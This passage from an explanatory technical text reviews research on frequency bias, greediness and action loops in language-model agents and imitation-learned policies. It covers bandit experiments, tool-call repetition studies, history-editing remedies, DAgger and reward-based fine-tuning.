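3. Calculate the model's probability for each of the ten buttons as the next press.
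4. Class the choice as "frequent" if it is the most common action in the log, "greedy" if it is the action with the best reward so far, and "other" if it is neither.

If one button was both the most common and the best, choosing it counted as greedy. Every "frequent" choice was therefore an avoidable mistake, because the log showed a better button.

The test used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2, a family of open models from 2024. The version with 2 billion parameters chose the frequent action 96% of the time, and still did so 70% of the time with 10 repetitions or fewer. The version with 27 billion parameters chose the frequent action only 14% of the time.

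They also measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few actions and high when it spreads the probability out:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a choice among ten equally likely buttons is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. If one button has 96% of the probability and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.37 bits. As the repetitions increased, entropy fell for the small model and rose for the large one. The test also needs the three classes because entropy alone can't reveal copying: a model that put 96% on the best button would also score 0.37 bits.

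These figures may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to apply to larger models, but said research on frontier models was still needed.

### Favouring the best button so far

The 27B model had a different fault, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. It explored too little and favoured the best action among the few it had tried. If the red button has given a reward of 0.5 and yellow is untried, a greedy agent keeps pressing red and never learns that yellow gives 0.9.

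In full games with ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They tried few new buttons after the first ten presses. With twenty buttons, even the largest model tried 45%.

Greedy choice and frequency bias can look the same in an ordinary game, because once a greedy player settles on the red button, red also becomes the most common action in the log. Experimenters can tell the two apart by writing the log in advance, which lets them make a poor button the most common one.

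The upper confidence bound, a standard rule for avoiding greediness, adds a bonus to each button's average reward. The bonus shrinks with each press of that button. The rule chooses untried buttons first. In the version that Schmied and colleagues illustrate, the bonus is $\sqrt{1/n}$ after $n$ presses. If red has averaged 0.5 over four presses, it scores $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$. If blue gave 0.2 on its only press, it scores $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$, so the rule chooses blue, while a greedy player chooses red.

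When asked to work out these scores before acting, the 27B model identified the right button 87% of the time. But it then pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58%, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

Making the model press every button once at the start helped more than any other method tested, and brought the 27B model close to the upper confidence bound algorithm. So the 27B model could use information about the buttons but did too little to collect it. Training on reward reduced both faults in the 2B model but removed neither. Such training doesn't always encourage exploration. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on bandits came closer to the best possible total reward but settled on one option sooner than the untrained model did.

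### Frequency, recency and pre-training

In the frequency-bias test, the repeated button is both the most common and the most recent action, so a model that always copied the last action in the log would choose the same button as one that always copied the most common action. A better test would make the most common, most recent and best buttons all different. In the logs below, blue always gives a reward of 0.1, green 0.9 and every other colour 0.2.

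| Order of presses | Most common | Most recent | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, green, blue, blue, blue, blue, blue, red | Blue | Red | Green |
| Red, green, blue, blue, blue, blue, blue, blue | Blue | Blue | Green |
| Blue, green, yellow, orange, pink, white, black, red | None | Red | Green |

The first two logs contain the same presses in a different order, so any difference in the probability of blue comes from order, mostly from recency. The first and third logs end the same way, so comparing them shows the effect of frequency. The five extra presses in the first log, which each pay 0.1, are further evidence against blue, so a player who used the rewards would choose blue less often after the first log than after the third.

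The tester should also rotate the colours and the order in which the prompt lists them, because the names of options can attract or repel a language model regardless of reward (*Semantic Bandits*, 2026). Schmied and colleagues' prompt ends with "What do you predict next?", which a model could take as a request to continue the sequence. Asking which button would earn the most would remove that ambiguity.

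Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated frequency from recency for calls to software tools. He placed a failed call in the log and measured how likely the model was to write the same call again. In two models with 135 million and 0.5 billion parameters, a second copy of the failed call multiplied that probability by about 28 on average, and a third roughly doubled it again. When the log held only one failed call, moving it back before several successful steps cut the probability by a little more than half. Recency explained only a small part of the overall effect. Both models are smaller than the smaller Gemma2, so the balance between frequency and recency may differ in larger models.

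Schmied and colleagues conclude that frequency bias is an artefact of supervised pre-training, partly because it resembles copycat bias in cloned policies. But the 27B model also learned by predicting text and showed little of the bias, so this kind of pre-training can't be enough to cause it. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so the bias could also have appeared or grown during instruction tuning. Testing each model before and after that stage would help to settle this.

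Pre-training may teach all these models that text often repeats itself, while only the larger ones learn to compare rewards well enough to do something else. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because within each model family Gumaan tested, the larger model was less likely to repeat the failed call. This result matches the traffic-light argument, in which a network copies only when copying makes fewer errors than the best alternative it has learned.

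### How a language model could copy from its prompt

One candidate mechanism is the induction head, which Gumaan cites as part of how a model copies. An induction head is a type of attention head, a component that draws information from earlier positions in the text. It finds an earlier passage that matches the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed that passage.

In the button game, each line of the log contains "Action=" followed by a colour. When the model has just written "ACTION=" in its answer, an induction head could match this with the earlier lines and promote the colours that followed "Action=" in them. Suppose the log records one press of each button, ending with blue, and then 50 more presses of blue. Blue then follows 51 of the 60 matches, so it would get 85% of the head's support if the head weighted every match equally. The rewards would make no difference,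 because the head copies only the colour.

This simple mechanism would produce frequency bias, and a head that gave more weight to nearby lines would add recency bias. But a real model combines many heads, some of which suppress copying. Schmied and colleagues didn't examine the heads in Gemma2, so their results don't show that induction heads caused the bias. Researchers could test this directly by disabling those heads in the 2B model and checking whether it still chose the frequent button.

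Few-shot prompts, which show a model several solved examples before a new question, produced similar biases in GPT-3-era models. If three of four example reviews were labelled "positive", the model leaned towards "positive" for the next one (majority-label bias). It also leaned towards the label of the last example (recency bias). An agent's log has the same form, except that the agent wrote the examples itself and some of them are wrong.

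Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that agents treat their own earlier replies as examples to imitate. They found that when a model writes the tenth token of a reply, it attends strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its previous replies. Attention to those replies grew as the conversation got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable. Copying would be expected to produce this pattern, but attention to a token doesn't prove that the model used it. Wan and colleagues also averaged attention over all the heads in the last layer, so they didn't isolate the heads responsible.

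### Newer models and action loops

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 for repetition using a two-option bandit game. In one version of the game, both options paid out 25% of the time. At the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The models almost always began with the first option listed, and in at least 90% of games they chose the same option at least 80% of the time.

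Sticking to one option did not reduce the expected reward in that game, because the other option was no better. In a second game, where one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, all three models chose the better one on at least 95% of turns at the same setting. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning. The results show rigid behaviour but do not establish its cause, because the option a model repeats soon becomes its most frequent and most recent choice, and often the one with the best results so far. The learning model that Wang and colleagues fitted to the choices has no separate term for repetition, which they suggest adding in future work.

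Agents with real tools can fall into longer loops. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop when an agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history in the prompt. With shortened histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs that had a loop and 12% of runs that didn't. Task difficulty may explain some of that gap, because a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure.

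Loops also occur in web browsing and games. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), 21% of one agent's actions were repeats, and the rate was only slightly lower, at 19%, for an agent that planned the whole task first. In the *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models have to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Gemini 3 detected a loop and corrected itself in one published game, but in another it made the same choice at several steps and never got out of the loop.

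### Copying an action or working it out again

An agent may make the same call twice without copying it, because the call looks like the right next step both times and the agent has no record of the first one. This is how the robot came to keep reopening a drawer it had already searched.

Deleting the record of an agent's earlier call helps to show whether the agent repeated the call by copying it or by working out the same answer again. Without the record, the agent should repeat the call less often if it was copying and more often if it was working out the answer again.

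Chen and colleagues ran this test on 300 shortened histories from Qwen3-8B. The model immediately repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the prompt included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when it included neither. Including them therefore prevented far more immediate repeats than it caused.

Gumaan's test seems to contradict this. He gave six small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, a plausible but wrong tool call together with its error message. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the wrong one rose from 0.06 before it appeared in the log to 0.54 afterwards. Most of the increase remained when he replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call, and he attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call itself.

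The two results are compatible because the calls came from different sources. Gumaan planted calls that the models were unlikely to write, so a model that later repeated one was probably copying it from the log. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had just chosen, so it was likely to choose them again if nothing in the prompt had changed. When Gumaan let a 0.5B model make its own mistakes, deleting the failed calls raised repetition in that experiment too.

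Forgetting doesn't explain every loop either. In Chen and colleagues' runs with shortened histories, 25.2% repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the prompt. Those agents may have copied the call, or they may have worked it out again and ignored the record. Researchers have also proposed causes unrelated to either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions an aversion to correct actions that are harder to carry out.

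### Changing what the prompt contains

The easiest remedies change the prompt or restrict the output without retraining the model. Gumaan compared six ways of handling failed calls, using one 0.5B model on 24 simulated office tasks.

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt keeps the call and its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
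| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| The prompt describes the error but omits the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| The prompt omits the failed step entirely | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| The prompt keeps the call, and software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| The prompt describes the error, and software blocks exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition because it restored the prompt that had produced the failed call. The model always chose its most probable output, so it made the same call again. More random sampling would weaken this effect. A short description of the failed step avoids the repeated call by changing the prompt without giving the model the exact call to copy.

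Less repetition didn't lead to a higher success rate. Blocking repeats left the number of solved tasks unchanged, and none of the methods that described the error increased it. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to count as a reduction. These comparisons are rough because, with 24 tasks, each task changes the success rate by about 4 points.

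Another approach is to shorten the whole history. Wan and colleagues compared four versions of the history on eight text-based tasks, including mazes, household chores and online shopping. Their "clipped" history grows to 12 turns, drops all but the latest turn, then grows again. The summarised version does the same but keeps a summary of the removed turns.

| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Summarised | Clipped |
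|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

Clipping's average score was at least as high as summarising's for all three models, so Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries help mainly by removing old replies. Some individual results differed from the averages. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on the household tasks with its full history but 54.5 with a clipped one.

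On CodeGym, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that summarising the history raised the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3% and lowered success from 31.7% to 25.1%. Cutting off old turns instead led to loops in 65.3% of runs. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. An agent in a maze can often choose its next move from recent turns, whereas a CodeGym agent may need a record of which items it has already marked. Wan and colleagues also measured scores and attention rather than loops, so reduced copying may not account for all of their gains.

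A more complete summary doesn't necessarily help. When Chen and colleagues added a list of every call or a ledger of attempted actions, agents still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. Software that refused duplicate calls and returned the earlier result reduced looping to 46.7% of runs, but the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before.

Rewriting the history can also introduce a new bias. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested GPT-4 and three other models on bandits whose options came in fixed groups, mostly pairs. Adding explicit comparisons of the payoffs to the history raised accuracy on the familiar groups from 75% to 82%. But accuracy on new pairings fell from 77% to 73%, because the models gave too much weight to whether an option had beaten the others in its original group.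 This is a reason to test a summary on choices it wasn't written for, although the bias here is not frequency bias.

Another approach is to vary the history. Schmied and colleagues tried shuffling the button names at every step and updating the log to match. This stops a model from favouring a particular colour, but if blue appeared seven times and is renamed red, red now appears seven times, so the frequency cue remains. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent solving a physical puzzle fell into fewer loops when its observations were moderately noisy, and looping correlated negatively with success (−0.69). The noise may have broken up repeated patterns in the prompt, but a correlation can't establish that, and most tasks need accurate observations.

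Any rule against repetition has to allow for useful repeats, such as scrolling down a long page or checking whether a file has finished downloading. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* stop only when they repeat an action more than three times on the same observation. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses rules to flag possible loops, such as when the agent keeps clicking near the same point, keeps scrolling or waiting, or alternates among a few actions. It then starts a recovery only if the model confirms that the proposed action would make no progress.

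## Correcting copying with expert feedback or reward

Recorded demonstrations rarely show what to do after a policy has made a mistake. An engineer can fill that gap by letting the policy act, then training it with an expert's corrections or a reward that scores its actions. Both methods require running a policy that still makes mistakes.

### What a rollout adds

In the 100-step traffic-light recording, the car never stays stopped at a green light, because the driver pulls away at once. A copying policy's own rollouts contain many steps where it does. If the light turns green at step 51 of a 100-step rollout and the car brakes until the end, an expert reviewing the rollout would label each of the last 50 steps "throttle".

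Adding those answers to the recording changes which policy has the lower training error. On the recording alone, copying the previous action is wrong on 1 of 99 predictions. With the rollout included, it is wrong on 51 of 198, or 26%. A policy that uses the light would still be wrong on about 3%.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", repeats this process over several rounds.

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
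2. Run the policy and record what it observes.
3. Ask the expert which action was right at those moments.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

The history contains the policy's own past actions, while the training targets are the actions the expert would have taken. Wherever the policy wrongly repeated an action, the expert's target differs from it, so copying raises the training error.

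Wen and colleagues included DAgger in their 2020 comparison on six simulated robots. The expert was a program that, unlike the policies, had access to velocities.

| Task | Plain cloning with history | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
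| Ant | 1,750 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Reacher | −64 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 688 (100,000 queries) | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |

In Walker2d, 100 queries barely helped, but 1,000 brought the policy to 89% of the expert's reward. In Hopper, most of the gain came from the first 100 queries. The further gain of 142 was smaller than the variation of about 200 between training runs. Humanoid stayed at 16% of the expert's reward even after half a million queries, so something other than a lack of corrections probably limited it.

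The adversarial method, which needs no expert queries, did about as well as DAgger with 100 queries in most tasks and much better in Walker2d (1,296 against 701). With 1,000 queries, DAgger beat it in all five tasks tested with that many, though only slightly in Hopper and HalfCheetah.

The table reports only rewards, and Wen and colleagues did not report how predictable DAgger's actions were, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from less copying. The queries also added data. The Ant demonstrations contained only 1,000 steps, so 1,000 labels could have doubled the training set. Comparing DAgger with plain cloning given another 1,000 steps of ordinary demonstrations would show how much labeling the policy's own rollouts matters.

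### When the expert knows something hidden

An expert's answers matter most when the expert knows something the policy has to work out. Swamy and colleagues studied tasks in which a hidden fact stays fixed throughout each episode and the policy can gradually infer it from results. They asked whether the policy eventually performs as well as the expert.

Swamy and colleagues first compared two learners over 2,000 pulls of a version of the gambling machine that Ortega and colleagues had used. One of the machine's five arms is correct, and the expert knows which. After each pull, the learner sees a plus or a minus, which is sometimes wrong. One learner treated its own past choices as the expert's, as cloning does. The other learned only from the feedback, as a policy trained on its own rollouts should.

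The second learner matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. The cloned learner matched the expert at some error rates and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in only one episode in five.

As in Ortega and colleagues' experiment, the cause is that choosing an arm can raise the learner's confidence in it by more than a bad result lowers it. Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time. A pull then multiplies the odds for that arm by 36. If the feedback is wrong 10% of the time, negative feedback divides those odds by only 9, so the learner gets stuck on the arm. With a 1% error rate, it divides them by 99, and the learner soon moves on. The two effects balance when the feedback error rate is between 2% and 3%.

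The same arithmetic implies that a less reliable expert can produce a better clone. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, a pull multiplies the odds by 6, and a minus that is wrong 10% of the time is enough to outweigh it. Swamy and colleagues also found this pattern, which they explain by the expert's histories overlapping more with the learner's when the expert makes more mistakes.

As in Ortega and colleagues' experiment, both learners calculated exact probabilities, so the result doesn't show how often trained networks fail in this way.

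#### Why early mistakes matter

Swamy and colleagues also proved bounds on the average reward per step that a learner loses, compared with the expert, over a very long episode:

$$\text{DAgger: gap} \le H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty) \qquad\qquad \text{cloning: gap} \le \sum_{t}\big(\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta_{\text{off}}(t)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ measures how far the learner's choices are from the expert's late in its own rollouts, and $H$ limits how much one mistake can worsen performance if the expert then takes over. For cloning, $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the corresponding error at step $t$ on the expert's histories, and $\delta_{\text{off}}(t)$ reflects how much uncertainty about the hidden fact remains given the history. DAgger's bound depends only on late errors, so a learner can make early mistakes and still recover. Cloning's bound sums the errors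 from every step. Methods such as GAIL, which need rollouts but no further answers from the expert, also have a bound that depends only on late errors.

To show why the sum matters, Swamy and colleagues describe a learner walking beside a cliff. At step $t$ it falls with probability $1/(t+1)$, and after a fall it earns nothing more. By step 99 the risk is only 1% per step, which would look good on a recording. But the chance of still being on the path after 99 steps is

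$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{99}{100} = \frac{1}{100}$$

The proof also counts falls by learners that have already fallen, so the calculated loss eventually exceeds the maximum possible. The conclusion still holds because nearly every learner falls at some point.

DAgger can match the expert only if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact, the network can use it, and mistakes are recoverable. A single mistake beside the cliff ruins the rest of the episode, so $H$ is very large and DAgger's guarantee is weak as well.

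The paper calls interaction with the environment "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and the copying that goes with them. This is defensible as a claim about guarantees but too strong as a claim about practice, because the cloned learner succeeded at some error rates and the adversarial method improved all six of Wen and colleagues' robots using only recordings.

#### Tests with trained networks

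Swamy and colleagues then trained networks to control two simulated robots that had to run at a speed chosen at random for each episode. The expert knew the target speed, but in HalfCheetah the learner saw only whether it was running above or below the target. In Ant, the learner saw the target only after 200 steps. Some learners received only the current state, while others also received the previous four states and actions.

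History lowered the cloned policies' reward on both robots but did not sharply reduce DAgger's. With enough time, DAgger with history also predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without it. In Ant, every learner's error fell when the target speed appeared, and DAgger's fell the most.

The result supports the theory, but some of DAgger's advantage may come from having more data. On HalfCheetah, the clones learned from 25 demonstrations, while DAgger had those plus 180 labelled rollouts of its own, about eight times as many runs in total. Training time was similar for both. Swamy and colleagues describe the clones' poor results as repetition of past actions, though they measured reward and prediction error rather than repetition.

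### Learning from reward

RL fine-tuning doesn't need an expert to label the right action. The policy tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. This should discourage copying wherever another action leads to more reward, but how strongly depends on how often the policy tries that action.

Take a policy with two actions. The copied one earns a reward of 0.2 and has probability $p$, and the better one earns 1. The average reward is $J = 0.2p + (1 - p)$. If $z$ is the score that the network gives the copied action before it turns scores into probabilities, the policy gradient, which is the slope of the average reward, is

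$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(0.2 - 1)$$

At $p = 0.9$ this slope is −0.072, so training lowers the score of the copied action. At $p = 0.999$ the slope is only −0.0008, 90 times weaker, although the rewards are the same. The policy has to try the better action to learn that its reward is higher, and there it does so once in a thousand steps instead of once in ten. If training follows this slope in small steps, moving $p$ from 0.999 to 0.9 takes about 75 times as long as moving it from 0.9 to 0.5.

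If an expert names the better action and training uses the standard classification loss, the push against the copied action equals $p$, the policy's probability of copying, so it rises from 0.9 to 0.999 as copying gets stronger. The push from reward fades when the policy is almost certain to copy, which may be one reason strong copying persists after training on reward. The absolute sizes of the two pushes aren't comparable, because an engineer can rescale either one.

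### The effect on frequency bias

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma2 models on button games of 50 presses, drawn from a pool of 512 games so that the models couldn't memorise the answers. The models wrote out their reasoning before each press. Training rewarded them for the points they won, subtracted 5 if they named no valid button, and penalised them for moving too far from the original model.

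The frequency-bias test was repeated on the 2B model after 30,000 updates, using the test's prepared logs. When the log contained 0 to 10 repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most common button fell from 70% to 35%. When it contained many repetitions, the share stayed high.

Most of the drop came from the model choosing buttons that were neither the most common nor the best so far. These rose from 8% to 35% of choices, while the best button gained only about 8 points, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had learned to choose the best button. Some of the other choices may have been sensible attempts to try something new, since the logs often left several buttons untried, but the test doesn't separate these from random errors.

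The weakening training signal could explain why training had less effect on logs with many repetitions, where the original model was more certain to copy. Schmied and colleagues collected 800 presses before each round of updates. If the better button had a probability of 0.001 on each press, it would have a 45% chance of never appearing in those 800 presses.

A simpler explanation is that the training games were too short. A game of 50 presses can't produce a log with 100 repetitions, so the model never practised on the longest logs in the test. The penalty for moving away from the original model could also have preserved some copying. A researcher could compare these explanations by starting some training games with a prepared log of up to 100 repetitions. If copying persisted at high repetitions, unfamiliar logs would be an unlikely cause.

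### Reasoning and exploration bonuses

Written reasoning was important to this kind of training. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained model that could reason. Doubling the 2B model's output limit from 256 to 512 tokens raised its performance to that of the trained 9B model, while limits of 16 or 64 tokens gave poor results.

Reasoning may help because the model can compare the rewards in the log before choosing a button. It also adds variety, since different lines of reasoning can lead to different buttons, and training needs that variety to find better actions. But Schmied and colleagues measured reasoning's effect on total reward, not on copying. Their description of the frequency-bias test suggests that they scored each button without letting the model reason first. If so, the test may overstate how often a reasoning model would copy.

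Reward training alone modestly increased the share of buttons that the 2B model tried in a ten-button game. The share fell during the first 10,000 updates, then recovered and ended 12 percentage points above its starting level. Schmied and colleagues then added an exploration bonus, which gave the model an extra point during training each time it tried a new button in that game. The bonus raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70% and brought the total reward closer to that of the upper confidence bound algorithm.

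A one-point bonus is large when the buttons' average rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the two-action example, it raises the reward of an untried better action from 1 to 2, so the push away from copying grows from 0.072 to 0.162 at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.999$, the push is only 0.0018 even with the bonus. The bonus therefore helps most when the model already tries alternatives fairly often. It also rewards untried actions whether or not they are good, which is harmless with coloured buttons but could be dangerous in a car. Schmied and colleagues don't report the frequency-bias test for models trained with the bonus.

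### Supervised training on a good expert

More supervised training can help even if supervised pre-training caused frequency bias, as Schmied and colleagues suggest. They recorded 32,000 games played by the upper confidence bound algorithm, a total of 1.6 million presses, and trained the 2B model to imitate them. The model's regret, the reward it lost compared with always pressing the best button, matched the algorithm's. This held whether the training examples included the algorithm's calculations or only its choices.

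So whether supervision produces poor choices depends partly on what the model imitates. Swamy and colleagues' theory suggests that cloning worked here because the algorithm chooses its next button from the same log that the model sees, which leaves no hidden information for the model to infer from past presses.

But low regret doesn't rule out frequency bias. After the first few presses, a good algorithm presses the best button most often, so a model could do well in these games by copying the most common press. Schmied and colleagues didn't repeat the frequency-bias test after this training, so it's unclear whether the model had learned to compare rewards.

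*When Greedy Wins* trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to play five-armed bandits, either by imitating the upper confidence bound algorithm or by learning from reward. In the main 7B results, training raised the average reward per step over 300 steps from 0.79 to between 1.01 and 1.05, compared with 1.04 for the algorithm.

The researchers also counted games in which the model never chose the best arm again after step 50. This happened in none of the 64 games before training, in four after supervised training and in one to five after reward training, depending on the reward. These counts are small, and the algorithm also did this in two games. The prompt gave the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm instead of a line for every pull, so this experiment provides little evidence about copying from a long log.

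The 3B model failed to improve when its reward depended on how good each chosen arm was. It did learn when it imitated the algorithm's worked examples or was rewarded for each choice that matched the algorithm's. The matching reward combines both kinds of correction, because the model chooses its own actions and an expert judges each one. However, the 7B model trained this way usually wrote a formula that looked like the algorithm's but could abandon an arm for good after a few bad results.

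### Repetition in agents that use tools

Chen and colleagues measured loops before and after training on CodeGym, using Qwen3-8B with summarised histories. Their method, DeLoop, pairs each looping call with the agent's next action that differs from it and isn't itself a repeat. Preference training on 8,000 pairs then makes the later action more likely than the repeated call, given the history just before the repeat. Building the pairs doesn't require an expert or knowing whether the agent solved the task.

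| Further training | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Reward for matching a known correct action | 52.7% | 25.0% | 14.23 |
| Imitating runs that solved the task | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.61 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
| DeLoop with pairs from other tasks added | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.94 |

In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeated call reduced the share of runs with a loop to 15.0%. So a reward that directly targets repetition can reduce it considerably.

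Rewarding a match with the correct action did far less. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. A group provides no signal if every response gets the same score. Chen and colleagues found that only 2.7% of groups were informative. Strong copying could cause this. With eight samples, a policy that copies with probability 0.9 produces a group with both copied and uncopied actions 57% of the time, but one that copies with probability 0.999 does so less than 1% of the time. But the uninformative groups might equally have contained different actions that were all wrong.

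DeLoop avoids the problem because its pairs supply the alternative action, so the agent doesn't have to sample it when it is about to repeat. In the two-action example, the initial push from preference training is the same whether the probability of repeating is 0.9 or 0.999. But the alternative may come from a failed run, so it isn't always a good action.

After training, Qwen3-8B looped less but solved almost the same number of tasks. It also took less than a third as many steps, which gave it fewer chances to repeat itself, so the rate of repeats per step would also be useful. But its choices do seem to have changed, because the share of tasks in which it proposed a call it had already made fell from about 70% to 13.6%. The larger Qwen3-32B benefited more, with loops falling from 38.5% to 12.9% of runs and solved tasks rising from 37.7% to 44.8%.

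Other work reports less repetition without an explicit penalty. *LiteResearcher* (2026) first trained a research agent with supervised learning, then rewarded it for correct final answers. The agent's searches became shorter, which the researchers attribute to it no longer repeating futile actions.

*PaperGuide* (2026) tracked repetition in an agent that reads scientific papers, using a score that starts at zero and drops by 0.1 for each extra copy of the agent's most repeated call, so making the same call five times would score −0.4. Repetition fell steadily during training, and the agent learned to change its search terms when it reused a tool. The score counts only exact copies, so rewording a useless search improves it as much as replacing that search with a better one.

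### Costs and risks

The effort needed to get an expert's answers depends on the expert. A person who labelled one state per second would need 17 minutes for 1,000 queries and 139 hours for the 500,000 used in Humanoid. People can say when a car should brake but not how much force every joint of a running robot needs, so these studies used programs as experts. Such a program may need a simulator that gives it the full state.

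Running a faulty policy in the real world is also risky, because a car that copies its recent actions may brake too late for a pedestrian. A safety driver can take over and show what the policy should have done, but an early takeover ends the rollout before the policy reaches the long, unusual histories in which it most needs correction.

A simulator removes the danger and makes rollouts easy to run, but errors in its physics or traffic can teach the policy something false. A policy that stops copying in the simulator may also start again on the road, where its cameras reveal past motion differently. The tests for copying therefore need to be repeated on real equipment.

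Training with rewards saves the expert's time but can require a lot of computing. Schmied and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs. A single 50-press game can take 25,000 tokens at 500 tokens per press, and they found that generating the games could take up most of the training time.

A reward can also be wrong. If a driving policy earned points only for distance, it would learn to leave a green light promptly but also to run red ones. A penalty on loops could discourage useful repeats, such as rechecking an unfinished download, which Chen and colleagues' definition counts as a loop.

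Reward does little to correct copying when the policy rarely tries alternatives, so an engineer could first train on expert answers or preference pairs at the moments where tests reveal copying. Once the policy tries alternatives reasonably often, reward can improve its choices among them, including where the expert's answer isn't the best one.
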